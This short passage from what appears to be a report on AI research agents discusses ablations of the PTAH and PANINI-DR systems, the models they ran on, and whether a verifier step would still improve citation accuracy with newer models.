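Both ablations used models that, by December 2026, were well behind newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra. PTAH's planner, research agents and verifier ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model from April 2025, and its writer ran on the related Qwen3-VL-32B. PANINI-DR ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

A newer model would probably avoid most of the formatting and tool-call errors that stopped PTAH's unverified runs. It is harder to predict how much a verifier would still improve citations. Newer models still make errors, such as the overstated conclusions that Singha Roy and colleagues found in reports by GPT-5.6 and recent Claude models. But many of these errors are subtler than an invented address, so a newer verifier would have to be good at catching subtle errors to match the gains in PTAH's ablation.
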